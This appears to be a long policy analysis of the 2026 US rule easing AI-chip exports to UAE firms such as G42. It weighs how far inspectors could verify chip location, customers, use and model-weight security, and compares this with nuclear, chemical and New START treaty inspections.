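| Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42, including G42 Cloud Technology | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |

The Abu Dhabi investment company MGX is not on the list, but BIS intends to "favorably review" license applications that involve it. MGX's suppliers still have to apply, so BIS can conduct a pre-license check or attach conditions to a license.

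The approval given to government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors and grantees. This could matter on a visit if a ministry's servers are in a contractor's building and the contractor uses them for its own work, because the contractor may then be an end user without approval.

The phrase "all end users" probably does not cover a cloud company's customers. An end user receives the item itself, and BIS had long held that renting out computing power was not an export. G42 can therefore probably rent its chips to companies not on the list, within the limits of the November 2026 rule on remote access.

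BIS also kept its restrictions on particular users and uses, even for recipients on the approved-entity list. As Covington explains, an exporter still needs a license to supply a company headquartered in China, and the catch-all rules on military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction still cover the training of models for Chinese parties.

Intermediaries do not need approval. For trade under STA, BIS states that purchasers and intermediate consignees need not be on the list, and the exception for AI chips depends only on the final recipient and end users. A trading company in Sharjah could buy the servers and a freight forwarder could store them, provided the servers ended up with G42. Because BIS no longer reviews an application first, the exporter has to check these parties. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) tells exporters to confirm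 that the list covers the recipient and all end users for the authorization they are claiming, and to keep screening for restricted parties, prohibited uses and sanctions.

BIS expected about 50 fewer license applications a year because more license exceptions would be available, and estimated that this would save $950 in paperwork. Those 50 applications are about 0.2% of the roughly 30,500 it handled in 2025. But the number of applications is a poor measure of how much review BIS gave up, since one application for AI chips can cover thousands of servers.

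### Joining the list

Any other company in the UAE can ask BIS for an advisory opinion on whether it qualifies. The secretary of commerce must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to notify the company and, if it qualifies, start adding it to the list.

BIS promises to assess companies that want to use STA case by case, based on US national security and foreign policy interests, including each applicant's ability to comply and its track record. It does not set out a separate test for AI chips or require a site visit before the decision, though the secretary could presumably ask for one. Thirty days would leave little time for a visit, since BIS allows 14 days for a pre-license check even where it has an officer nearby.

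### The date of April 6, 2027

BIS states in its explanation of the rule that G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep their approved status if they have not become US companies by April 6, 2027. But the regulation itself contains no reference to nationality, and under it the approval expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

Covington combines the two passages and concludes that the approval will expire unless the companies become American first. But under the regulation's text alone, G42 could become a US company and still lose its approval if BIS issued no notice, or remain Emirati and keep it if BIS agreed. BIS does not define "U.S. companies" in the rule, so it is unclear whether G42 would need American owners, an American headquarters or only an American legal form.

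The expiry date gives an inspector more leverage than anything else in the rule, because the approval ends without BIS having to prove a violation or even act. If G42 turned an export control officer away in February 2027, it would put its April supply at serious risk. But expiry would stop only new license-free deliveries. The rule does not require G42 to return or switch off the chips it already has.

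### How the list compares with the 2024 authorization

The approved-entity list asks much less of a company, at least in public, than the Data Center VEU did.

| | Data Center VEU (2024) | Approved-entity list (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the company may use the chips | At named data centers | At any of its sites in the UAE |
| Who decides on new applicants | Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, unanimously | The secretary of commerce, after consulting two other officials |
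| Published security conditions | Plans for physical security, computer security and suppliers | None |
| Reports to BIS | Twice a year | None published |
| On-site review | The company agrees in writing | No published agreement |
| Host government's role | The committee considers its assurances | BIS cites the May 2025 framework |

The Defense Department's role has changed the most. It had a vote in 2024, but under the 2026 rule it has no formal part in decisions on new applicants. The national security adviser may well still ask for its views.

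The list also omits the Emirati companies' sites. BIS included an address column for G42 and Core42 but entered only "reserved". Under a note to the table, the companies in it may receive items at any of their addresses in the UAE. As written, the note covers only items shipped under STA, which neither company may use, so it looks like a drafting mistake. Nothing else in the rule limits their AI chips to particular sites, and the table of American companies has no address column.

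In the invented example of the 80 missing servers, an unapproved second building would have put the company in breach of a Data Center VEU. But an approved company in the UAE can move servers between its own buildings without breaking any published term, so the officer would have to locate all of the company's buildings before concluding that anything was missing.

There may be good reason to keep the addresses out of a public document, since Iran's armed forces have named Stargate UAE as a possible target. BIS may have a private list, which would serve an inspector just as well as long as the company had to keep it up to date.

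### Whether approved recipients have agreed to checks

STA, one of the authorizations in the rule, can require a recipient to promise to admit US officials. According to eCFR's *License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)*, a recipient must normally sign a statement before the exporter ships anything under this exception. In it, the recipient promises not to pass the goods to a prohibited user and to hand over its export records if the US government asks. For military items in BIS's "600 series", and for certain satellite and spacecraft items, a private recipient must also agree to an end-use check.

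This promise does not cover license-free AI chips. They belong to neither class of goods, and an exporter that needs no license does not need STA or the accompanying statement. G42 and Core42 cannot use STA in any case. Microsoft might sign such a statement for satellite equipment, but it would be agreeing to a check on that equipment, not on its AI servers.

Emirati agencies have promised even less, because governments in group A:5 do not have to sign the statement and the UAE joined that group in July. The sample forms for military and satellite goods in BIS's guidance, *License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)* (2014, last updated in 2017), add that BIS "will not require an end-use check" if the recipient is an A:5 government. The forms do not cover AI chips, but if BIS followed the same policy for chips, a data center belonging to the Emirati armed forces would be exempt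 from checks, even though it is one of the places where an outsider would find it hardest to learn how the chips were being used.

Under the same guidance, BIS may check any item subject to the EAR, including one that needed no license, so it can choose to check a delivery to G42. As far as the public rules show, however, G42 has not agreed in advance to let the officer in.

If G42 refused a check, BIS could put it on the Unverified List, and G42 would then have to promise to cooperate with checks before suppliers could ship it more chips without a license. But BIS would have to be willing to list the UAE's most important AI company. BIS could also remove G42 from the approved-entity list by amending the regulation, which it can do without a public comment period.

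### The conditions on chips already delivered

The July rule may also have ended the conditions that BIS attached to earlier licenses. The regulation on licenses releases foreign recipients from such conditions once "the licensed items" can be exported without a license. The recipients remain responsible for earlier violations, and the items remain subject to the EAR.

From July 10, G42 and Microsoft could receive AI chips without a license. On a plain reading, the security and reporting requirements that the Commerce Department had called rigorous in November 2025 stopped binding G42 less than eight months later, at least as license conditions. The validated end-user program has the same provision, and BIS's *SNAP-R FAQs* add that when a change to the control list removes the license requirement, the conditions also stop applying to the company's continued use of items it already has.

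BIS could counter that the provision was meant for goods it had exempted from licensing more generally. The July exemption depends on who receives the chips, and the same server still needs a license if it goes to an unlisted company in the same country. The requirements may also appear in a contract or an agreement between the two governments, which the provision would not cancel. BIS has not publicly explained how the provision applies to chips in the UAE.

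Exporters have an incentive to take the looser view. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026) advises them to assess promptly whether they can restructure existing licensed shipments or pending applications to use a license exception. An officer visiting G42 now would need to know which conditions BIS considers still in force. If the approval lapses in April 2027, G42 will need licenses for new chips again, but the provision does not state that the old conditions return.

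### The argument that the UAE has earned this treatment

BIS's main justification is that the UAE is a trusted ally. It cites decades of cooperation against Iran and the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) identifies the operation as the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. The Emirati ambassador in Washington makes a similar case in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (Al Otaiba, 2026), describing cooperation across six US administrations and noting that only one other country shares the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner.

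BIS also points to the remaining safeguards. Unapproved buyers still need a license, the restrictions on dangerous users and uses still apply, and an export control officer works in the UAE. Eight of the ten companies on the list are American and must answer to US authorities. BIS could add that an approved list lets its staff spend less time on well-known buyers and more on obscure trading companies, where smuggling is easier to hide.

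Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argues that the UAE's new U.S. export status will strengthen AI security. Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reports that he was responding to commentary he called "inaccurate". The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership* summarizes an event where Al Kaissi stressed that the control regime had to be "verified", with physical security, cybersecurity and practical ways to ensure compliance.

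G42 has made real concessions to win this trust. It removed Huawei equipment as part of its 2024 deal with Microsoft, and in February 2026 it built monitoring to US specifications into its data centers, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. But neither the July rule nor any published term of the approval requires G42 to keep that monitoring running. G42 has a strong commercial reason to do so before April 2027, and the two governments may have agreed on it privately.

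An alliance is better evidence of a government's intentions than of what happens inside a particular data center. The UAE could be loyal to the United States while an employee or customer of one of its companies was not. If the Emirati government is trustworthy, visits should be easier to arrange, which is a reason to write them into the approval.

### The objections: money, China and enforcement

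Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the rule on the day BIS announced it and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about possible national security risks. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report, describes the financial connection behind much of the criticism. MGX, whose license applications BIS now intends to favor, had used USD1 to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. USD1 is a stablecoin, a digital token designed to hold a steady value, issued by World Liberty Financial, a company with ties to the Trump family.

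Before the July rule, Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee counted at least ten policy actions by the administration that benefited the UAE. They linked these actions to an investment in World Liberty Financial. Sheikh Tahnoun, the UAE's national security adviser, who also controls G42, backed the investment. The staff wrote that the actions raised the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme.

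The sequence of events does not prove that anyone traded chips for money. BIS has given military and commercial reasons for the rule, and the United States made the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, under the previous administration. But even if nobody made such a bargain, the allegation matters for inspection because BIS's main lever is the threat to withdraw an approval, and that threat is less believable if Emirati officials think the president's family would lose money by it.

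Other critics focus on China. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm with History of Tech* (2026) pointed to G42's alleged history of transferring technology to China, and noted that the head of BIS was describing enforcement as understaffed at the same time. Mattone's *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (2026), an analysis in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, reports critics' fear that G42's computing power could end up rented to Beijing.

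BIS answered part of this objection with its November rule on remote access, and G42 can point out that it gave up Chinese equipment at some cost. BIS still can't tell who is using the chips on a given day without customer records or monitoring data, and the published rule gives it no regular claim to either. This seems a stronger objection than the one about motives, because anyone can confirm it by reading the rule.

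### American owners for G42

G42 began looking for American investors almost at once. On July 15, the Emirati daily Al Bayan relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company was considering selling them some of its shares (*«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين*, 2026). By September, according to The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, G42 was in exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies to secure access to chips after April 2027. There is no public sign that the talks have led to a sale.

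A minority sale would probably not make G42 a US company in any ordinary sense. A majority sale might, but the new owners could still leave the management, the data centers and much of the influence in Abu Dhabi. BIS has not defined what counts as a US company, so it can decide how much change to require.

American ownership would help an inspector because BIS could demand documents from the parent company in the United States and penalize it there for false statements. Officers would still need the host government's consent to enter the data centers.

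If G42 became American and BIS approved it on the same terms as Amazon or Microsoft, its approval would have no end date and it could also use STA. BIS would then have more ways to obtain G42's records but would lose the regular chance to ask for a visit before renewing the approval. BIS could keep both by setting a new expiry date, or by making on-site review a condition of the notice it must issue before April 6.

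### Saudi Arabia still needs licenses

Saudi Arabia's Humain won approval for the same amount of computing power as G42 in November 2025, under requirements that the Commerce Department described in the same words, but BIS did not include Saudi Arabia in the July rule. Suppliers still need licenses to send advanced AI chips to Humain, and an American cloud company that can equip its own data center in Abu Dhabi without a license needs one to do the same in Riyadh. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress on July 14 that the administration no longer intended to write a general replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule and would focus on other new rules. Licensing is less convenient for Saudi Arabia but gives BIS more control, because it can make a pre-license check before each new approval, limit the quantity and require access for its officers.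 The July rule also gave Humain no reason to think that its existing conditions had lapsed.

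## What visits can verify at a data center, and what they have verified in the UAE

BIS can still question a Saudi buyer before approving a shipment of AI chips, but it has given up that step for approved recipients in the UAE. More therefore depends on what its officers find there after delivery. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) describes the July rule as moving Washington's control from prior licenses to checks by Commerce Department officials stationed in the Emirates.

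Visits are better at confirming that chips are present than at confirming who uses them or whether an AI model has been stolen. Chips sit in heavy racks that an officer can find and count, but customers may be in another country, and copying a model leaves the original in place.

### Whether the chips are there

An officer can confirm that chips are present by looking inside the server hall, but first needs to know which halls to visit. The approved-entity list gives no addresses, so the officer needs a private list from the company or BIS. The officer should also see the machines running, because a company might store chips in boxes until it can sell them.

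Public evidence from the UAE is thin even on this simple point. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* reports the Emirati ambassador's statement that the first chips under the 2025 agreement arrived in May 2026, but does not identify the buyer or the building. Epoch AI estimated in late November that Stargate UAE had no operating capacity. If both are right, the chips went to another site, or they were at Stargate UAE but not yet in use. An officer with the delivery papers could probably find out in a day which of these is true.

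### Whether they are the declared chips

A rack with the right label can contain older chips or no chips at all. To check, the officer has to compare the serial numbers on the hardware with those in the exporter's records. Since labels can be forged, a stronger test is to switch the machine on, read the identity that each chip reports electronically, and run a short calculation that an older chip could not finish in time. The officer needs technical help and a trusted computer for this test, because the operator's own screen could display false results.

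Testing every rack at a large site would take a long time. The Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips for G42, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72, so a hypothetical site with 486 racks would hold 34,992 of them, almost the whole allowance. If each rack took ten minutes to test, the officer would need 81 hours.

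The alternative is to test a random sample. Suppose the site has N racks, K of them are missing or false, and the officer tests n. The probability of finding at least one bad rack is:

1 − C(N−K, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a things. The bottom of the fraction is the number of samples the officer could draw, and the top is the number of those samples that contain only good racks. The fraction is therefore the chance of missing the problem.

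Suppose 24 of the 486 racks are bad, about 5% of the site and 1,728 chips. The first rack the officer picks has a 462/486 chance of being good. If it is, the second has a 461/485 chance, and so on. Multiplying ten such fractions gives the chance that all ten racks are good, about 60%, so testing ten racks gives the officer about a 40% chance of finding at least one bad one. To reach 95%, the officer must test 56 racks, which would take a little over nine hours.

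| Racks tested | Chance of finding a problem if 24 are bad | If 5 are bad | If 1 is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 2% |
| 20 | 64% | 19% | 4% |
| 56 | 95% | 46% | 12% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 69% | 21% |

When only one rack is bad, the formula reduces to n/N, because the officer finds it only if it is in the sample. Testing 56 racks gives a chance of 56/486, or about 12%, and 95% confidence would require testing 462 of the 486. An officer could notice one empty space by walking the aisles and counting, but not if the owner had filled it with a dummy. The loss of one rack would be fairly small, equivalent to about 180 H100s if one GB300 equals two and a half.

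These probabilities hold only if the officer chooses the racks at random, from a complete list, and without telling the operator in advance. They also assume that the test exposes every false rack it is used on. If it exposed only half of them, the chance of finding a problem with 56 tests would fall from 95% to about 76%.

An owner could also remove four chips from each of 432 racks, which yields the same 1,728 chips. Almost any sample of ten racks would then include a rack with chips missing, but the officer would have to count the chips inside to notice, because all the racks would be in place with genuine labels.

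No serial-number list, sample size or inventory result from an Emirati data center is public.

### Whether they stay there

A visit shows where the chips are only on that day. An officer who drew a fresh sample of ten racks every three months would have an 87% chance of finding at least one of the 24 bad racks within a year, if they were bad all year. But an owner who sold them the day after a visit would have three months before the officer returned. Tamper-evident seals could show that someone had opened or moved a rack between visits, and electronic location checks could shorten the time that chips go unchecked.

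Even honest operators remove faulty chips. If they replaced 5% of the chips in the 486 racks each year (an invented rate), about 1,750 would leave the site, slightly more than the 24 racks contain. A dishonest owner could record stolen chips as faulty. To rule this out, the officer would have to match the site's repair records with the manufacturer's record of returned chips, which the manufacturer may hold in another country.

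Approved recipients in the UAE can move chips between their own buildings, so a company could show the officer the same rack at two sites. To prevent this, the officer would ideally check all of the company's sites at the same time.

### Whether only permitted customers use them

Since November 19, 2026, US law has restricted Chinese companies' remote access to many foreign data centers. According to Morrison Foerster, a new section of the regulations, § 744.24, requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

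The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's peak speed. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. A GB300 scores about 60,000 because TPP counts its very fast low-precision calculations, so about 200 are enough. Those would fill just under three of the 486 racks in the example.

BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centers. If a cloud company provides a Chinese customer with 5 million TPP at each of three linked sites, the total is 15 million and the rule applies, though an officer at any one site would see an amount well below the limit. The rule also covers later changes of use, such as a data center signing up Chinese customers after the chips have arrived.

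The control on remote access also applies to G42. BIS has now put that control in part 744 of the regulations, and it noted in its July rule in the Federal Register that approval does not override the restrictions in that part.

Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". The legality of older arrangements is less clear. In May guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told genuine data-center operators who otherwise followed the rules that they did not have to stop using their chips. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's November statements about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable". An officer who finds a Chinese customer may therefore need to know when the service began before deciding whether anyone broke the rules.

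A visit to the server hall does little to help find such a customer. The officer needs the contracts, bills, login records and a record of which machines each customer used. A mismatch, such as an account without a contract that used 500 chips for a month, gives the officer something to investigate. Even if the records agree, the officer still has to find out who owns each customer. A company registered in Singapore may have a parent in Shenzhen, which the officer would have to learn from company registers and intelligence files rather than from a visit to Abu Dhabi.

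The officer can also compare the computing power available with the amount the operator billed customers for. In a 30-day month, the 34,992 chips could provide 25.2 million chip-hours. A hidden customer using 300 chips around the clock would need 216,000 of those hours, less than 1%. Since some chips are always idle or under repair, an operator could hide that much use fairly easily unless the officer had reliable logs from the machines.

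G42's data centers have no public customer list. Stargate UAE may be simpler to check, since Epoch AI expects OpenAI to use the chips there. The officer would start with one direct customer, an American company whose records US authorities can demand in the United States.

### Whether they do only permitted work

US rules also restrict what permitted customers may do with the chips, for example by barring work on weapons of mass destruction. An officer visiting a data center can't tell by looking at the machines whether they are being used to design a drug or a missile.

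Power readings, network traffic and job schedules can help distinguish training a large model from answering users' questions. Training usually keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks while they exchange data, whereas answering questions involves many small, separate jobs. These records don't show what the work is for, so the officer would need to see the customer's data and code or rely on the customer's description of them.

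The design of Emirati data centers may make this harder. A 2024 Semafor article described years of Emirati investment in making data very difficult for anyone but its owner to read. According to Semafor, G42's efforts began as a response to the Cloud Act, a 2018 US law. The law obliges American technology companies to hand over customer data under subpoena in criminal investigations, even if they store it abroad. Encryption that protects customers from foreign governments also prevents a visiting US officer from reading those customers' work.

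Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, have the strongest reasons to refuse to explain what they use their chips for, and there is no public information about any US check on their work.

### Whether model weights are secure

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere. A company that runs an advanced model in Abu Dhabi has to store the model's weights there, so a thief may want the weights more than the chips.

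An officer can inspect the locks and guards, ask who has access, and check that the company screened a few of the people named in the entry log. A specialist could also attempt a break-in, with the owner's permission. But neither can prove that the model weights haven't already been copied, because copying leaves the originals in place.

A thief could copy a one-terabyte file out of the building in about 13 minutes over a connection carrying 10 gigabits a second. If the operator limited outgoing traffic to 100 megabits a second, the transfer would take about 22 hours, which gives security staff time to notice. During a visit, an officer can test whether such a limit works, but needs the traffic logs to know whether the operator kept it in place afterward.

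It is also unclear which rule an officer would be enforcing. The AI Diffusion Rule created an export classification for model weights, but BIS removed that classification in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. Without it, an officer could call poor security a violation only if it breached a condition in the data center's own approval, and the published approvals in the UAE contain no such condition. Companies such as OpenAI have a strong commercial interest in protecting their weights, and may inspect security at the campus more closely than BIS does.

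### Visits by US officials

No US agency is known to have released the result of a visit to a named Emirati data center. In the July rule, BIS mentions the export control officer in the UAE and its work with local authorities, but does not give the number of visits or any findings. Kessler, who heads BIS, did not mention visits to Emirati data centers in prepared testimony in July 2026, and neither did Peters, the head of export enforcement, in February.

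Two letters from members of Congress cite no findings from visits, favorable or unfavorable. In August, Senator Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the Commerce Department what analysis it had done of the risk that people linked to China's military or intelligence agencies might use G42's chips. Two weeks later, a letter published by Rep. Kamlager-Dove's office (2026) asked what changes in the UAE's conduct had convinced the department that the risk of diversion had gone.

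US officials may still have made visits. BIS has long had an officer in the UAE, and its resident officers average roughly 150 checks a year each. Microsoft was running thousands of licensed chips there before 2025, so an officer has probably checked at least one shipment to an Emirati data center. BIS rarely publishes the result of an individual check unless it puts a company on a public list or someone faces charges, so its silence about a particular building is about as likely after a good visit as after no visit.

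The July rule is slightly stronger evidence. BIS was justifying a large increase in trust, so it had good reason to mention a record of successful data-center checks, even without naming the sites. Instead it cited the officer's presence. BIS may have seen no need to publish more, or it may have made few such checks.

### Statements by the two governments

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, gave the most detailed US assurance at a hearing on February 24, 2026, listed in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Advancing National Security Through Commercial Diplomacy* (2026). *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips* (2026), a news article reposted by MEXC, reports that he described "very thorough due diligence". He testified that the Emirati government had taken "verifiable steps" to address US concerns about its connections to China. Asked about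 G42's own former ties to China, he said they were over "to the best of his knowledge".

"Verifiable" means that someone could check the steps. Helberg may have known that US officials had checked them, but the reported testimony does not describe a visit, a count of chips or a review of customer records. A company can also cut its ties to Chinese suppliers and still have a Chinese customer it has not identified.

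Other officials were apparently less confident. According to a Politico report cited in Warren's letter, Commerce Department staff warned that the technology could reach China, and the administration overruled career staff when it raised the UAE's status. The public does not know whether those warnings drew on visits. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it is unclear what the United States got in return for relaxing its controls. A published right to inspect the chips would have been one clear benefit.

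### Reports from operators

Microsoft's disclosure of its licenses gives quantities that an officer could compare with an inventory. However, the company reported these quantities itself, and the September 2025 figure is what BIS allowed Microsoft to ship, which may differ from what had arrived.

G42 (2025) reported in November 2025 that it had three machines on the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, including the second and third fastest in its region. Machines are ranked by their speed on a standard calculation, normally run under the owner's control. A ranking is therefore fairly good evidence that enough working chips to reach that speed were together on the day of the test, but not of who has used them since.

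G42 should also have filed reports with BIS under the conditions of its November 2025 approval, though none are public. BIS may know a good deal about G42's chips from these reports, at least for the months before the July rule put those conditions in doubt.

### What G42 runs and what it has announced

G42 bases its case for trust on its Regulated Technology Environment, which it says restricts who can enter the buildings and log in to the machines, screens staff, keeps continuous logs and separates regulated systems from others. G42 aligned the environment with the principles of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Following those principles is less demanding than passing an independent audit against each control.

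In November 2025, G42 claimed that the environment had been "approved" under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. BIS is not known to have published that approval. In a March 2026 statement, the two governments credited G42 with progress on the environment. This is some confirmation that US officials were following the work, but "progress" also suggests that it was unfinished.

On February 23, 2026, the day before Helberg testified, G42 announced another system, the Assurance Compute Framework. It would check where the chips are, use cryptography to track how they are used, and combine the results in a continuous "Common Operating Picture". G42 presented the framework as a model for other members of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries cooperating on supply chains for AI and critical minerals.

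| Part of G42's system | Status G42 described publicly |
|---|---|
| Access controls, staff screening, logs and separation of systems | Part of the Regulated Technology Environment |
| Checks on the location and physical control of chips | Announced as an intention in February 2026 |
| Cryptographic tracking of use | Announced as an intention in February 2026 |
| Continuous view of location, control and authorized use | Announced as an intention in February 2026 |

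The Next Web later wrote that G42 had already built US-specified monitoring into its data centers. In its own announcement, G42 stated only its "intent to develop and implement" the framework. G42 may have switched on some parts since then, but no US agency is publicly known to have confirmed that the new checks work.

Helberg was also cautious. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) quotes him calling the framework a "pilot" on a "voluntary basis" that "could" give American policymakers "total transparency". A voluntary system gives BIS no right to the data if G42 withdraws. The announcement also promises "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which could mean anything from a live feed to a quarterly meeting.

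G42 has not explained how it would check location. One method is to send a chip a challenge that can be answered only with the chip's secret key, and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from less than 150 kilometers away. BIS could use this to distinguish a chip in Abu Dhabi from one in Shenzhen, but not to tell which Emirati building a chip was in. The test also depends on the key staying secret, because a thief who copied it could answer from a different machine.

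Cryptographic tracking can make a log hard to alter. If each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, anyone who deletes a record breaks the chain, and an outsider with an earlier copy can detect it. But cryptography doesn't ensure that the entries are accurate. If a customer opens an account through a front company, the log will record the front company's name.

Such a system would make an officer's visits much more useful. The officer could choose 56 racks from the display and check whether each was where the system showed it, or have staff disconnect one to see how quickly the display changed. Between visits, BIS could watch for chips that moved or stopped responding. However, if G42 controls the sensors, the keys and the display, BIS would still be relying on the company's own reports, though it would receive them faster. Much therefore depends on whether US officials or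 an independent auditor can test the equipment and keep their own copy of the records.

### Why so little is public

There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A visit report may describe guards, entrances and networks at a site that Iran's armed forces have named as a possible target. It may also reveal customers' names and how much computing power they buy. If an officer suspects diversion, publishing the finding would warn the people involved before investigators could collect evidence. US law generally protects export license applications from public disclosure for similar reasons, though congressional committees can request them.

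Diplomacy is another reason to keep the results of visits confidential. Publishing a failure would embarrass a close partner, and the Emirati government might respond by allowing fewer visits. But confidentiality also lets officials in both countries keep quiet about a failure because it would reflect badly on a deal they negotiated.

Secrecy makes it hard for anyone outside the executive branch to judge the policy. Kamlager-Dove's letter, which the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee also signed, asked the Commerce Department for the text of any agreements with the UAE on export controls or diversion. Congress needs that text to know what US officers have a right to see, and it needs the number and results of visits to know whether they use that right. Congress and the public lack both, as do the Emirati companies' competitors, who cannot know what standard they would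 have to meet.

The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommends publishing the security and reporting requirements in the November 2025 approvals, mainly so that chipmakers and data-center operators know what to expect before they invest. Publication would also help inspection, because outsiders could see which promises an officer can test. The published requirements could describe locks, logs and customer checks in general terms without revealing any building's layout.

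BIS could publish some results without endangering a site. It could report how many data-center checks it made in the UAE each year, how many it could not complete, and what share of the exported computing power its officers had located. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's majority published comparable totals for China in 2024 without identifying the companies.

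## What makes an inspection treaty-grade

A treaty inspection differs from an export check more in what the host has promised, and what happens if it breaks the promise, than in how secret the inspection is. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants around the world, also keeps information confidential. It can publish even a summary of the material it monitors in a country only if its board of member states decides to and the states concerned agree. But the agency must tell the inspected state what it concluded, and its board can act on the results.

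In a treaty-grade inspection, inspectors have a right under a binding agreement to check what a party has declared, with agreed procedures and consequences for refusal. Examples include nuclear safeguards inspections, chemical weapons inspections and the visits that the United States and Russia made under the New START treaty, although "treaty-grade" is not a legal category.

### Three inspection systems

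Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, a model text from 1972, covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors broader access. The IAEA says the protocol's main aim is to provide assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities. IAEA (2026) lists 144 states where the protocol was in force at the end of 2025, including the UAE, which has accepted it since December 2010. The Emirati government therefore already owes foreign inspectors access to its nuclear sites.

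The Chemical Weapons Convention has banned chemical weapons since 1997. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) make routine visits to declared sites, including some ordinary chemical factories. Any member can also request a short-notice challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory.

Under New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, the two countries exchanged data about their forces and inspected each other's bases. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones, according to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* shows that the United States had made 14 inspections and Russia 12 by October of the second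 year.

Inspection visits under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia barred US inspectors in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty could last at most 15 years from February 5, 2011 (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2020), and it expired in February 2026.

### A binding duty to admit inspectors

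A system passes this test if the host state has promised in a binding agreement to let inspectors in, and so must make its companies comply. A US nuclear regulation, *§ 75.42 Inspections*, requires plant operators who have received notice to admit IAEA inspectors at all reasonable times. Operators may send an escort, who must not delay the inspectors. Because the government and the company are both bound, neither can blame the other for a refusal, as each could under BIS's original Validated End-User program in China.

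The host keeps some choices. For example, it can reject an individual inspector, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. But if repeated rejections impede inspections, the agency's board can take up the matter.

An obligation to admit inspectors does not guarantee them access, but it gives the inspecting agency an agreement to cite when access is refused. In June 2026, Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to admit nuclear inspectors (Reuters, 2026). Two days later, the head of the IAEA insisted that an interim US–Iranian accord required Iran to give them access.

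### Declarations to check

Inspectors also need a declaration detailed enough for a visit to prove it wrong. Under New START, each side declared the number, location and technical characteristics of its weapons. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have 30 days after joining to declare the precise location and quantity of any chemical weapons they have. The IAEA's Additional Protocol requires a map of each nuclear site and a general description of every building on it.

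In a nuclear declaration, a state reports its opening inventory of nuclear material, adds what has arrived and subtracts what has left. It then compares the result with a physical count, and inspectors take their own measurements. The difference between the recorded total and the count is called "material unaccounted for".

The same method would work for chips. Suppose a data center starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and sends 300 away for repair. Its books should show 11,700. If an inspector counts 11,640, the operator has to explain the other 60.

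Nuclear reports are also more frequent than those under the Data Center VEU. A state must report a change in its inventory within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. If a server arrived on January 2, BIS would learn of it by early March on that schedule, rather than as late as July 15.

### Agreed notice and access

An inspection passes the third test if both sides have agreed how much warning inspectors give and where they may go. The IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice before a routine inspection of a plant that handles plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, and a week at most other plants. It may also make some routine inspections without notice. Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors already at a site can ask to see any other place on it with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances.

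The agreements also limit how much inspecting a host has to put up with. For a plant that handles plutonium, the maximum number of inspector-days a year is:

30 × √E

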